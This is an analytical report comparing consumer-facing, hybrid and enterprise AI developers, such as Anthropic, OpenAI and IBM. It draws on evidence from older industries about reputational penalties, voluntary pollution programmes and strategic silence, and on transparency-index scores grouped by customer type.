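# Do consumer-facing and enterprise AI firms develop different safety cultures and risk appetites?

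## Who buys AI, and how buyers could shape safety

AI developers have different kinds of customers. OpenAI became famous for ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can use for free or by subscription. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, earns most of its revenue from companies and programmers. Some developers seek government customers, and most of the largest sell to every kind of customer they can. Customers can leave, complain, sue or insist on conditions, so the ones a developer depends on may influence how much danger it accepts and how openly it reports harm.

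A consumer-facing firm depends mainly on individual users for its income or growth. An enterprise firm sells mainly to other businesses, by contract, and a hybrid firm sells to both. In an interview with Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that selling to businesses pulls a developer towards safety, while consumer firms end up competing for people's attention. The opposite is also plausible, because the public can punish a careless company in ways that a corporate purchasing department rarely tries. Much depends on whether public backlash (costly public reaction to a firm's conduct, such as boycotts, bad press, lawsuits or political attention) makes a firm more careful or leads it to hide more.

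### Safety culture and risk appetite

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The operators had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state, but disobedience alone could not explain the accident. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, nobody had ever set out some of the vital operating rules or told the plant's management how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

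Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the advisory group defined its term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. The group expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", so it listed signs that an inspector could look for, such as a safety unit that reports to senior management and a written policy that puts safety above production schedules. Later writers have not agreed on a definition. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists several, the plainest being "The way we do things around here". For AI developers, a workable definition is the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation report, discuss and act on danger.

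In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into several parts, including a reporting culture, in which staff tell managers about mistakes and near misses. In a just culture, the organisation punishes recklessness but not honest errors. In a learning culture, it draws the right conclusions from the reports and changes what it does. These parts depend on each other, because staff who expect blame stop reporting, which leaves managers with nothing to learn from.

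Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take to reach its goals. A firm of tree surgeons that accepts jobs beside power lines that its competitors refuse has a large risk appetite. It still has a strong safety culture if its climbers report every frayed rope and the foreman stops work until a new one arrives. A firm that only trims hedges, but docks the pay of anyone who admits to damaging a cable, has a small risk appetite and a poor safety culture.

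AI developers can combine any risk appetite with any safety culture. One might release a powerful model early but study its failures honestly, while another might release little and hide bad news. Outside pressure could also move appetite and culture in different directions. For example, a scandal might lead a board to withdraw a product but also discourage engineers from putting their concerns in writing.

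### The customers of eight developers

The most detailed figures are for Anthropic, which filed a prospectus with the US financial regulator in October 2026 to go public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, reports figures from the amended prospectus. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from metered use, for which customers pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and 21% came from subscriptions. More than 11,900 accounts that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied 26%.

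Neither of these divisions separates businesses from the public. Companies buy subscriptions for their office staff, and programmers working alone can pay for metered use. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes even the largest accounts as a mixture of "organisations and prosumers". Prosumers are individuals who use a product as heavily as a professional would. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that enterprise customers brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue. That is close to the 79% from metered use, but the two figures measure different things.

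The evidence on other developers is coarser, consisting of user counts or judgements. For example, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) classes Amazon and IBM as enterprise-focused.

| Developer | Main buyers of its AI | Evidence on the mix | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The public, through ChatGPT; businesses | More than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in August 2026 (Sacra); more than 1 million business customers in December 2025 (Kahn) | Hybrid, leaning to consumers |
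| Anthropic | Businesses and programmers; individuals | 74% of revenue from accounts worth $100,000 or more a year, 26% from smaller ones (Sacra) | Hybrid, leaning to businesses |
| Google | The public, through the Gemini app and Search; businesses, through its cloud service | More than 1 billion monthly Gemini users in August 2026 (Sacra) | Hybrid |
| Meta | The public, with advertisers paying | Classification from its products: free assistants inside its social networks | Consumer-facing |
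| xAI | The public, through the Grok chatbot; some businesses and government bodies | Classification from its products: Grok runs inside the social network X | Consumer-facing, with a smaller business side |
| Amazon | Businesses, through its cloud service | Enterprise-focused (Wan and colleagues) | Enterprise |
| IBM | Businesses | Enterprise-focused (Wan and colleagues) | Enterprise |
| Cohere | Businesses and governments | Classification from its products: models and workplace tools under contract | Enterprise |

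Most chatbot users pay nothing, so user counts measure reach rather than income. Meta's paying customers are advertisers, but it counts as consumer-facing because they pay for the attention of individual users. Amazon is well known to consumers as a shop but sells its AI models mainly to companies.

### Why most large developers sell to everyone

One reason is that a developer pays to train a model once, whoever uses it afterwards, so each new group of buyers helps to cover the same bill. These bills are very large for frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its revenue for the first nine months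 of 2026 was $33.2 billion. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that reached the press and are cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Companies with costs this high have little reason to turn away any kind of paying customer.

The same people use AI at home and at work. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* points out that both individuals and companies pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. More than 60% of Americans who use AI say they use it for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Someone who likes a chatbot at home may ask an employer to buy it.

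OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ in degree, and they differ more in consumer reach than in business sales. The forecasting firm Emarketer, whose figures MediaPost also carries, expected 36.6% of US internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4% to use Claude. In mid-2025, Anthropic reported to investors $3.1 billion from selling other companies direct access to its models, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion, Kahn writes. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in data from the payments company Ramp, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Comparing the two companies can so show more about the effects of exposure to the public than about what happens when a developer has no business buyers. They also have different founders and histories, and a comparison of only two firms cannot separate the effects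 of those differences.

### Two things called safety

When a company buys an AI model, it wants one that follows instructions, does not invent facts and does not leak its secrets. Anthropic's sales staff call this safety, or at least treat it as part of safety. Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, described the customer's test to Kahn as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" All of this is reliability for the buyer, which is different from protecting third parties from severe harm. Third parties are people who are neither the AI firm's customers nor its users, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers a criminal has disabled with the help of an AI model.

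Some safety work protects both customers and third parties. Making a model harder to trick into ignoring its rules protects a buyer's trade secrets, and it also protects people who might be harmed if someone used the model to get instructions for a biological weapon. But a model that carries out a customer's order to break into another company's network would pass Jensen's test while harming a third party. A customer can stop paying for an unreliable model, but the third party has no contract with the developer and no payments to withhold.

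Courts can make the developer pay for some of that harm. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the liability limits in its contracts may not hold and that a severe enough incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. The second warning matters more here because once the possible damage exceeds everything a developer and its insurers could pay, any further damage adds nothing to the developer's expected bill. Customers pay for reliability at every level of harm, but not for the protection of third parties.

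### Five predictions

Customers could affect a developer's conduct in several ways, and some of them pull against each other.

1. Exposure to the public makes firms careful. A firm that millions of people know has more to lose from a reputational penalty, the loss it suffers, beyond fines and damages, because others trust it less. After a backlash it should withdraw or repair the product, and the repair should outlast the headlines. Consumer-facing firms should also take fewer risks than enterprise firms before anything goes wrong.

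2. Exposure to the public makes firms secretive. Research into a product's harms can end up in a newspaper or a courtroom, so the cheapest defence is not to do the research, or not to write it down. A firm under attack would then publish less and restrict what its staff may study, while the product stayed much as it was.

3. Expert business buyers enforce care. A bank can employ specialists to test a model and can write its demands into a contract. Customers in finance and health care pushed the software company Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought Claude more secure than its competitors, one of its managers told Kahn. If buyers like these have real influence, safety improvements should follow their audits, contract terms and lost orders. The harder test is whether the improvements also protect outsiders, or stop at reliability.

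4. Business and government buyers demand capability and privacy at the cost of safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate work, and a developer cannot look back for misuse in records it does not have. Yet many companies want zero data retention, a contract term under which the AI provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. Enforcing the rules costs sales too. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, which comes to roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. On this view large customers should win exemptions, and safeguards should loosen after complaints from buyers.

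5. Customers matter little beside founders, rivals and law. Anthropic's seven founders, for instance, will control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Firms with similar customers should then behave differently under different leaders, and firms with different customers should change course together when a competitor releases a stronger model or a new law takes effect.

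More than one of these can be true of the same company. Backlash might lead a firm to fix its product and stop publishing its research, making it both more careful and more secretive. Business buyers might demand a reliable model and, in the same contract, terms that make misuse harder to detect.

### Three questions for every case

To tell the predictions apart, one can ask of a driverless-car crash, a chatbot scandal or a military contract who could punish the firm, how its conduct changed, and how its disclosures changed.

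Who can punish an AI firm is often less obvious than its customer list suggests. Forty million small customers can hurt Anthropic only if a great many of them leave at once, whereas its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. PitchBook considers business customers less likely to leave than consumers, because contracts bind them while consumers stay only out of habit. But much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, as Franzen notes, so a large buyer can hurt the company by using its models less. Regulators can also punish a firm. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded information from Anthropic on matters including privacy and product safety, although the company sells mostly to businesses.

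A firm's conduct and its disclosure should be assessed separately, because a drop in reported incidents may mean either that the product has become safer or that the firm has stopped counting. Product changes, court records, regulators' files and outside tests can help show which happened. Enterprise firms are harder to judge, since a clean public record may mean that a firm has caused less harm or only that its customers keep quiet about it. When a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the family can go to a journalist, but when a model makes a costly mistake inside an insurance company, the insurer and the developer may both prefer to settle privately.

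## What studies of older industries found about public pressure

Economists have estimated reputational penalties in older industries from changes in share prices. A company's shares usually fall when a newspaper first reports that it is under investigation. Part of the fall reflects the fines and damages investors expect, and the rest is an estimate of the reputational penalty.

### Who punishes whom

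*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) applied this method to companies accused of defrauding private parties. The companies lost $60.8 million in share value on average, according to a summary from the University of Washington. Fines, restitution and other legal costs made up only about $3.3 million (5.5%) of that. Karpoff and Lott attributed the other $57.5 million to lost future sales and higher costs.

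The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms accused of breaking environmental law also lost share value, but by amounts similar to their legal penalties. The following details come from the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, which covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by 0.62% on average, while legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, which leaves little of the loss to attribute to reputation. Excluding cases where the first news was of a settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss rose with the fine or damage award, regardless of the type of harm or who brought the action.

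Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced these findings and repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Share prices fell less than in the earlier cases, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average.

The price falls are good evidence that the news lowered the company's value, because little else is likely to change for one company on the day the news breaks. It is less certain how much of a fall reflects legal costs and how much reflects damage to reputation. That estimate depends on what investors expected the courts to do, and they may have already known some of the bad news.

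The contrast probably arises because fraud hurts people who trade with the firm and can change their terms, while pollution mostly hurts third parties, who have no payments to withhold. Suppose a manufacturer of water pumps cheats its customers out of $5 million. A court orders it to repay them and adds a fine, for a total of $6 million. Some customers leave and others insist on lower prices, so annual profit falls permanently by $2 million. At a discount rate of 10%, that lost profit is worth $20 million today. Shareholders lose $26 million in total, and the $20 million reputational penalty makes up 77% of it.

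Now suppose the same firm instead pours solvent into a river and does $5 million of damage to villages downstream. The legal bill is again $6 million. The pumps work as well as before and cost the same, so customers stay and shareholders lose only the $6 million.

If each offence brings the firm $4 million and it has an even chance of getting caught, the average cost is $13 million for cheating and $3 million for dumping solvent. Only dumping is profitable, and it will remain so unless the law becomes stricter, though the owners' scruples could still stop it.

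The example assumes that pump buyers do not care about the river. Some buyers do care, and members of the public may be more willing than a purchasing department to act on that concern. If so, firms that sell to the public should clean up more than firms that sell to other businesses.

### Consumer contact and the 33/50 programme

The best-studied test comes from the US chemical scare of the 1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report their annual releases of more than 320 toxic chemicals, and the government published the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The chemical company Monsanto discovered that it was one of the country's largest polluters and, before the public could react, promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90%. Other firms acted only after citizen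 groups had named the worst polluters in a full-page newspaper advertisement.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to build on this with a voluntary scheme, the 33/50 programme. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Firms that joined received public recognition and technical help, and could drop out without penalty.

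In Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (1994), the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason examined which firms had joined the EPA's 33/50 program, a voluntary effort to cut releases of toxic chemicals. About 1,100 of more than 7,000 firms had joined. Arora and Cason had no direct measure of firms' contact with consumers, so they used industry advertising spending instead. Firms in industries that spent more on advertising were more likely to join, as were large firms and those that released large volumes of the chemicals.

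Joining does not seem to have made the regulator more lenient. Of 23 companies fined under the main toxic chemicals law in 1993, eight were members, and they received the highest fines. Later work supports the view that image mattered. Innes and Sam (2008), summing up the earlier studies, list green marketing and potential legal liability among the reasons for joining.

The advertising result is a correlation, and it concerns whether companies joined the program, not whether they reduced pollution. Industries that advertise heavily may differ from others in many ways, including how cheaply they can replace a solvent. The EPA's recruiting also seems to have mattered a great deal. Participation reached 60% at one point among the 555 companies that it first invited and consulted closely, but stayed below 15% among some 6,000 that it approached later with less effort.

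Between 1990 and 1991, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 21%, compared with 8% for other chemicals in the inventory. In the two years before that, releases of the other chemicals had fallen faster. Arora and Cason concluded that the programme had made a difference. However, releases of the 17 chemicals had already fallen by 16% from 1988 to 1990, so firms were almost halfway to the 33% target before the EPA sent its first invitation.

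Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, came closer to isolating the programme's effect. They studied the chemical industry and corrected statistically for firms' choice to join, since firms already planning to cut pollution might have been the most eager to sign up. Members still reduced their releases by more than non-members, although by less than the programme had aimed for. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, but it depends on an accurate statistical model of why firms joined. Non-members also cut the 17 chemicals faster once the programme began, perhaps because safer substitutes became easier to buy. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect.

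Evidence from activist campaigns also suggests that public pressure works better on well-known companies. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon and colleagues, 2016) examined campaigns against US corporations in the 1990s and early 2000s, looking for combinations of circumstances that tended to accompany success. Far-reaching protest helped activists when the target was highly visible, or when government action or heavy media scrutiny supported the campaign.

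These patterns come from campaigns that took place, and activists choose their targets. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, studied media and online criticism of 451 multinational companies between 2006 and 2009. Large, visible firms in industries close to the consumer, such as food and clothing, and firms in controversial industries, such as tobacco and mining, drew more criticism than others. Breitinger and Bonardi warn that activists therefore leave many other firms with little scrutiny. If activists target the companies they expect to give way, their record against famous brands will look better than it would if they picked targets at random.

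### Responsible Care

The chemical industry sells largely to other businesses, but the Bhopal disaster showed that it could still lose the public's trust. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered when others were careless. In October 1989, the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

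The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. For example, they called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

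King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the scheme worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the same federal inventory of releases and weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and line of business. To measure visibility, they asked business students which company names and brands they recognised.

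The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. They think some firms may have used membership to hide poor performance, since a poor performer inside the scheme looks much like a good one. They compared firms over time and controlled for fixed differences between them, but firms were not randomly assigned to the scheme, so this result is also correlational.

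Whether firms sell to consumers or to businesses is a poor explanation for the two programmes' different results. Khanna and Damon also studied the chemical industry, whose members had much the same customers whether they joined the EPA's 33/50 programme or their own association's. A better explanation is that the 33/50 programme set a percentage and a date for cutting named chemicals, and anyone could check the figures. The two studies also measured different things, and cuts in 17 chemicals need not show up in an index of 246.

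Comparing members with non-members could also miss the effect of public anger, because if it pushed the whole industry to improve, both groups would improve together. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry had been cleaning up over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Responsible Care may have added nothing to an improvement that was already under way.

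The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes need impartial checks, as well as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. He also cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's work with helping to improve Responsible Care. In that case, public embarrassment over a weak scheme seems to have led to a stricter one.

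### When silence pays

A company that fears criticism can also publish less. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models this choice mathematically. It defines greenwash as disclosing good news about a firm's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, which creates too favourable an impression without any false statement. One example is a US government register in which electricity companies could report greenhouse gas reductions from individual projects. From 1995 to 2003, participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and emissions fell at companies that did not take part.

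The model has five steps:

1. A firm has two projects that could harm the environment. Each succeeds with probability *r*, which everyone knows. A success is worth *u* to the firm and a failure is worth a smaller amount, *d*.
2. The manager learns the result of each project early with probability *θ*. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a result or does not have one.
3. The manager decides what to publish, with the aim of keeping the share price high. Withholding a result is possible but lying is not, because outsiders can verify whatever the firm publishes.
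4. Investors value the firm from what it has published and from what silence usually means.
5. If the firm reports one success and nothing else, an activist investigates. With probability *α* the activist discovers the truth, and if the firm was hiding a failure, a campaign costs it an amount *P*. The expected penalty for greenwash is therefore *αP*.

The activist in this model punishes hypocrisy but leaves alone firms that admit a failure or make no claims. The threat therefore matters only to a manager who knows of one success and one failure. However severe the punishment, a manager with only good news publishes it, and one with only bad news says nothing.

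In this example of how the threat works, a success is worth $100 million, a failure is worth nothing, and the manager has an even chance of knowing each result. The expected penalty for greenwash is either zero or $100 million. A trusted firm succeeds 90% of the time and a distrusted firm 40% of the time, and each has one known success and one known failure. The table gives each firm's value in millions of dollars, after subtracting any expected penalty.

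| What the firm reports | Trusted firm, no penalty | Trusted firm, penalty | Distrusted firm, no penalty | Distrusted firm, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the success | 182 | 90 | 125 | 40 |
| Success and failure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 164 | 155 | 50 | 50 |

Without a penalty, both firms do best by reporting only the success. With the penalty, that becomes the worst choice for both. The distrusted firm then publishes everything, because if it stayed silent, investors would assume the worst and value it at $50 million. The trusted firm publishes nothing, because investors would think its manager probably does not know the results yet. Two projects with unknown results at such a good firm are worth $180 million on average. Investors lower that to $155 million to account for possible hidden failures, which is still far more than the $100 million the firm would be worth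 if it published everything.

When the expected penalty is at least *u* − *d*, firms whose chance of success *r* is above 1/(2 − *θ*), or about 67% in the example, stay silent about a mixed record. Firms with a worse chance disclose it in full. A smaller expected penalty leaves some greenwash in place, mainly among firms with middling chances of success. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that activists who want more disclosure should choose their targets carefully, since the threat of a backlash may lead some firms to "clam up".

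Disclosure also depends on how often the manager learns the results. If the trusted firm installs a good monitoring system, so that its manager learns each result 95% of the time instead of 50%, the line moves up to about 95%, above the firm's 90% success rate. Investors no longer accept ignorance as an excuse for silence. Staying silent would now bring the firm only about $62 million, so under the same penalty it reports both results.

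This gives a manager a reason not to install the system. In the model, monitoring adds nothing to the firm's value at the outset and makes bad news harder to hide later. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study by Delmas that found many US companies declined to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. If fear of exposure stops a firm from measuring harm, its engineers also lose information they could use to improve safety.

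The model is theoretical, so it shows what could happen under its assumptions but does not estimate how often it does. It also assumes that the activist does not change the firm's conduct or its chance of failure. Some evidence fits the part of the result about openness. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space given to environmental issues in their annual reports. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the extra pages can contain greenwash.

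There is also evidence that fear of criticism can keep companies quiet about their good practices. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) studied why some companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of firms with good environmental and social records, did not publicize their membership. They argue that firms avoid publicizing a good record when critics could use the claim to call them hypocrites. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, they warn campaigners that monitoring companies could stifle the practices they want to encourage. In the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush*, Lewis adds that sustainable practices really spread when prominent companies such as Walmart adopt them, so it matters if those companies go quiet.

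These findings are correlations, because campaigners do not choose companies at random. They also concern whether firms disclose good news, such as a certificate or an award. A firm that hides a certificate may be running its factories as before, and its silence about an award is only indirect evidence that it would hide an accident.

### What repeated boycotts do

Companies may find it harder to stay silent when the attacks continue. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. They recorded boycotts against each company, whether it began to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject, and how it treated shareholders who submitted proposals on social issues. A hostile company asks the financial regulator for permission to leave a proposal off the ballot, while a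 more receptive one allows a vote or agrees to the request.

Companies that activists targeted more often were more likely to adopt the reports and committees, and companies that adopted them became more receptive to activists afterwards. McDonnell and colleagues think that firms introduce these measures to defend themselves and then find that the measures have unintended effects. Staff have to collect figures for the report, outsiders can hold the company to what it has published, and independent directors have a duty to ask questions.

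Their main example is Nike. For years activists accused it of relying on sweatshops, and it replied that it did not own the factories. In the late 1990s protests broke out at more than 40 universities that had contracts with the company. Nike adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. In 2001 it began to publish an annual responsibility report and created a board committee with four independent directors. Nike is a highly consumer-facing company, but the protests that preceded these changes took place at universities that bought from it under contract.

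The study followed the same companies over 17 years and found that the boycotts tended to come before the committees. This is better evidence than a snapshot, but it does not prove that boycotts caused the change. Firms under attack may also have had new managers or worried investors, and activists may have returned to companies that they sensed were weakening. Being receptive to shareholder proposals is also different from making factories safer. Nike's audits are a change in conduct, but the study mainly measures how companies deal with their critics.

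Lyon and Maxwell's model helps reconcile the results on boycotts and hidden certificates. By the late 1990s Nike had little good reputation left to protect by staying silent, so it could gain from being more open. By contrast, people already think well of a company on a sustainability index, and boasting invites scrutiny. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

If developers of AI and driverless vehicles behave like these older firms, public pressure should improve their conduct most where outsiders can measure the harm and a regulator or large buyer can act on it. Well-regarded developers that know little about their own failures would be the most likely to respond by saying less publicly.

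## How AI developers score, by type of customer

Since 2023, outside groups have graded AI developers on how much they disclose and how carefully they handle the risk of severe harm. Sorting the grades by type of customer gives a rough test of the predictions. Enterprise firms score much higher than the others on disclosure. Hybrid firms score highest on handling severe risks, while most enterprise firms score lower or are not graded.

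### The transparency index

The most detailed comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The index's third edition, which appears to be the latest, came out in December 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper on it, by Wan and colleagues, in 2026.

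Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and the measures against them. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

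The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though stricter indicators may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI models and tools to companies, scored 72. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 66, and Amazon scored 39. These four enterprise firms averaged 68.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the seven hybrid firms averaged 30 and the two consumer-facing firms averaged 22.5. The hybrid firms were Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35), China's DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26), France's Mistral (18) and xAI (14). The consumer-facing firms were Meta (31) and the image generator Midjourney (14). One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 produce the published average of 40.69.

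Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask what data the developer used and how it tested the model. IBM advertises to such buyers with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust." Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework can do little with a list of data sources. If this explanation is right, expert buyers influence at least what developers disclose.

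The index's earlier results complicate that explanation. Six companies have appeared in every edition. In 2023, Meta (54) and OpenAI (48) scored highest of the six, and AI21 Labs (25) and Amazon (12) scored lowest. By 2025, AI21 Labs was first and OpenAI and Meta were at the bottom. The indicators changed between editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the change in order is large. Amazon was also selling models to businesses in 2023, and that evidently did not make it open. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to companies' own choices, since nothing in the market forces them to disclose much or prevents them from doing so.

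### Testing the enterprise lead

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the groups contain only four, seven and two firms. Of the 715 possible ways to choose four of the 13 firms, only 3 give an average score of 68 or more. The harder problem is that the enterprise firms differ from the others in more than their customers.

All four enterprise firms wrote their own transparency reports, as did Meta, but only two of the seven hybrids did (Google and OpenAI). The researchers compiled reports for the remaining six firms from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Writing a report helps a company's score because the company can disclose information there for the first time. These companies may also be more open in general. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, they averaged 4.6 points,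 against 3.5 for the rest. Among the companies that wrote their own reports, the enterprise firms still scored higher, averaging 68 against 38 for Google and OpenAI.

The enterprise group also consists entirely of companies that chose to file a report. The researchers scored six companies that did not file, all of them hybrid or consumer-facing. Cohere declined to take part and has no score, and one unnamed company replied that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused firms. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to file in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. If Cohere had scored 25, the average for firms that did not file, the enterprise average would have fallen to 59, still almost twice the hybrid average.

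Wan and colleagues define hybrids crudely, as companies with both a mobile app for consumers and a programming interface that lets other companies use their main model. This puts Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from large accounts, in the same group as xAI. Moving Anthropic to the enterprise group and xAI to the consumer group gives averages of 64, 30 and 20, so the order of the groups does not depend on how those two companies are classified.

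Company size explains little. By the published scores, the six established technology companies average 41 and the seven start-ups 40. (The paper prints a wider gap, 46.4 to 35.6, but the higher figure is correct only if one leaves out xAI.)

The kind of model probably matters more than the type of customer. Enterprise firms lead by the most on the 34 indicators about training data, computing power and other inputs, where they earn about five times as many points as the rest. The companies thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. These are small sums in an industry where a single developer signs computing commitments worth hundreds of billions.

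Their stated reasons for withholding information mostly concern competitors. On 27 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantages. Google argued that disclosing figures on computing could help rivals work out its methods. A firm that isn't competing to build the most capable model has fewer such secrets, whoever its customers are. Amazon, the enterprise firm most like the frontier developers, scored below Anthropic and Google. It had the same result as Google on 82 of the 100 indicators.

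### Disclosure about risk

Five of the index's indicators deal directly with risk, including whether the company tests for risks before release, publishes the results and names the outsiders who checked them. Five more cover mitigations, the measures that reduce those risks, and seven cover monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses misuse and security incidents. Much of the index has little to do with danger; for example, a company can earn points for reporting how much water its data centres used. The averages below come from the published scores.

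| Group or firm | All indicators | Risks | Mitigations | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four enterprise firms | 68% | 60% | 60% | 79% |
| Seven hybrid firms | 30% | 23% | 34% | 31% |
| Two consumer-facing firms | 23% | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| Anthropic alone | 46% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI alone | 35% | 60% | 80% | 71% |

Enterprise firms still lead as a group, but OpenAI and Anthropic match their average on risks and beat it on mitigations. Amazon and Writer each score only 40% on risks. The low hybrid average comes largely from Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, which score zero. OpenAI leans towards consumers and Anthropic towards businesses, yet they score the same on risks and mitigations.

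With so few indicators, each answer moves a firm's score by 20 percentage points. It is also hard to tell from a point for testing which dangers the company tested for. IBM scored 100% on risks, and the results it submitted cover explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot would care about all of these. None is specifically about biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, where the victims would mostly be third parties.

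### Care about severe harm

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. The first commitment was to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, for dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, hacking and the control of autonomous systems. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased models from theft and to report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are.

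Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta tied at 67%, although Amazon sells its models to businesses and Meta offers its assistants to the public.

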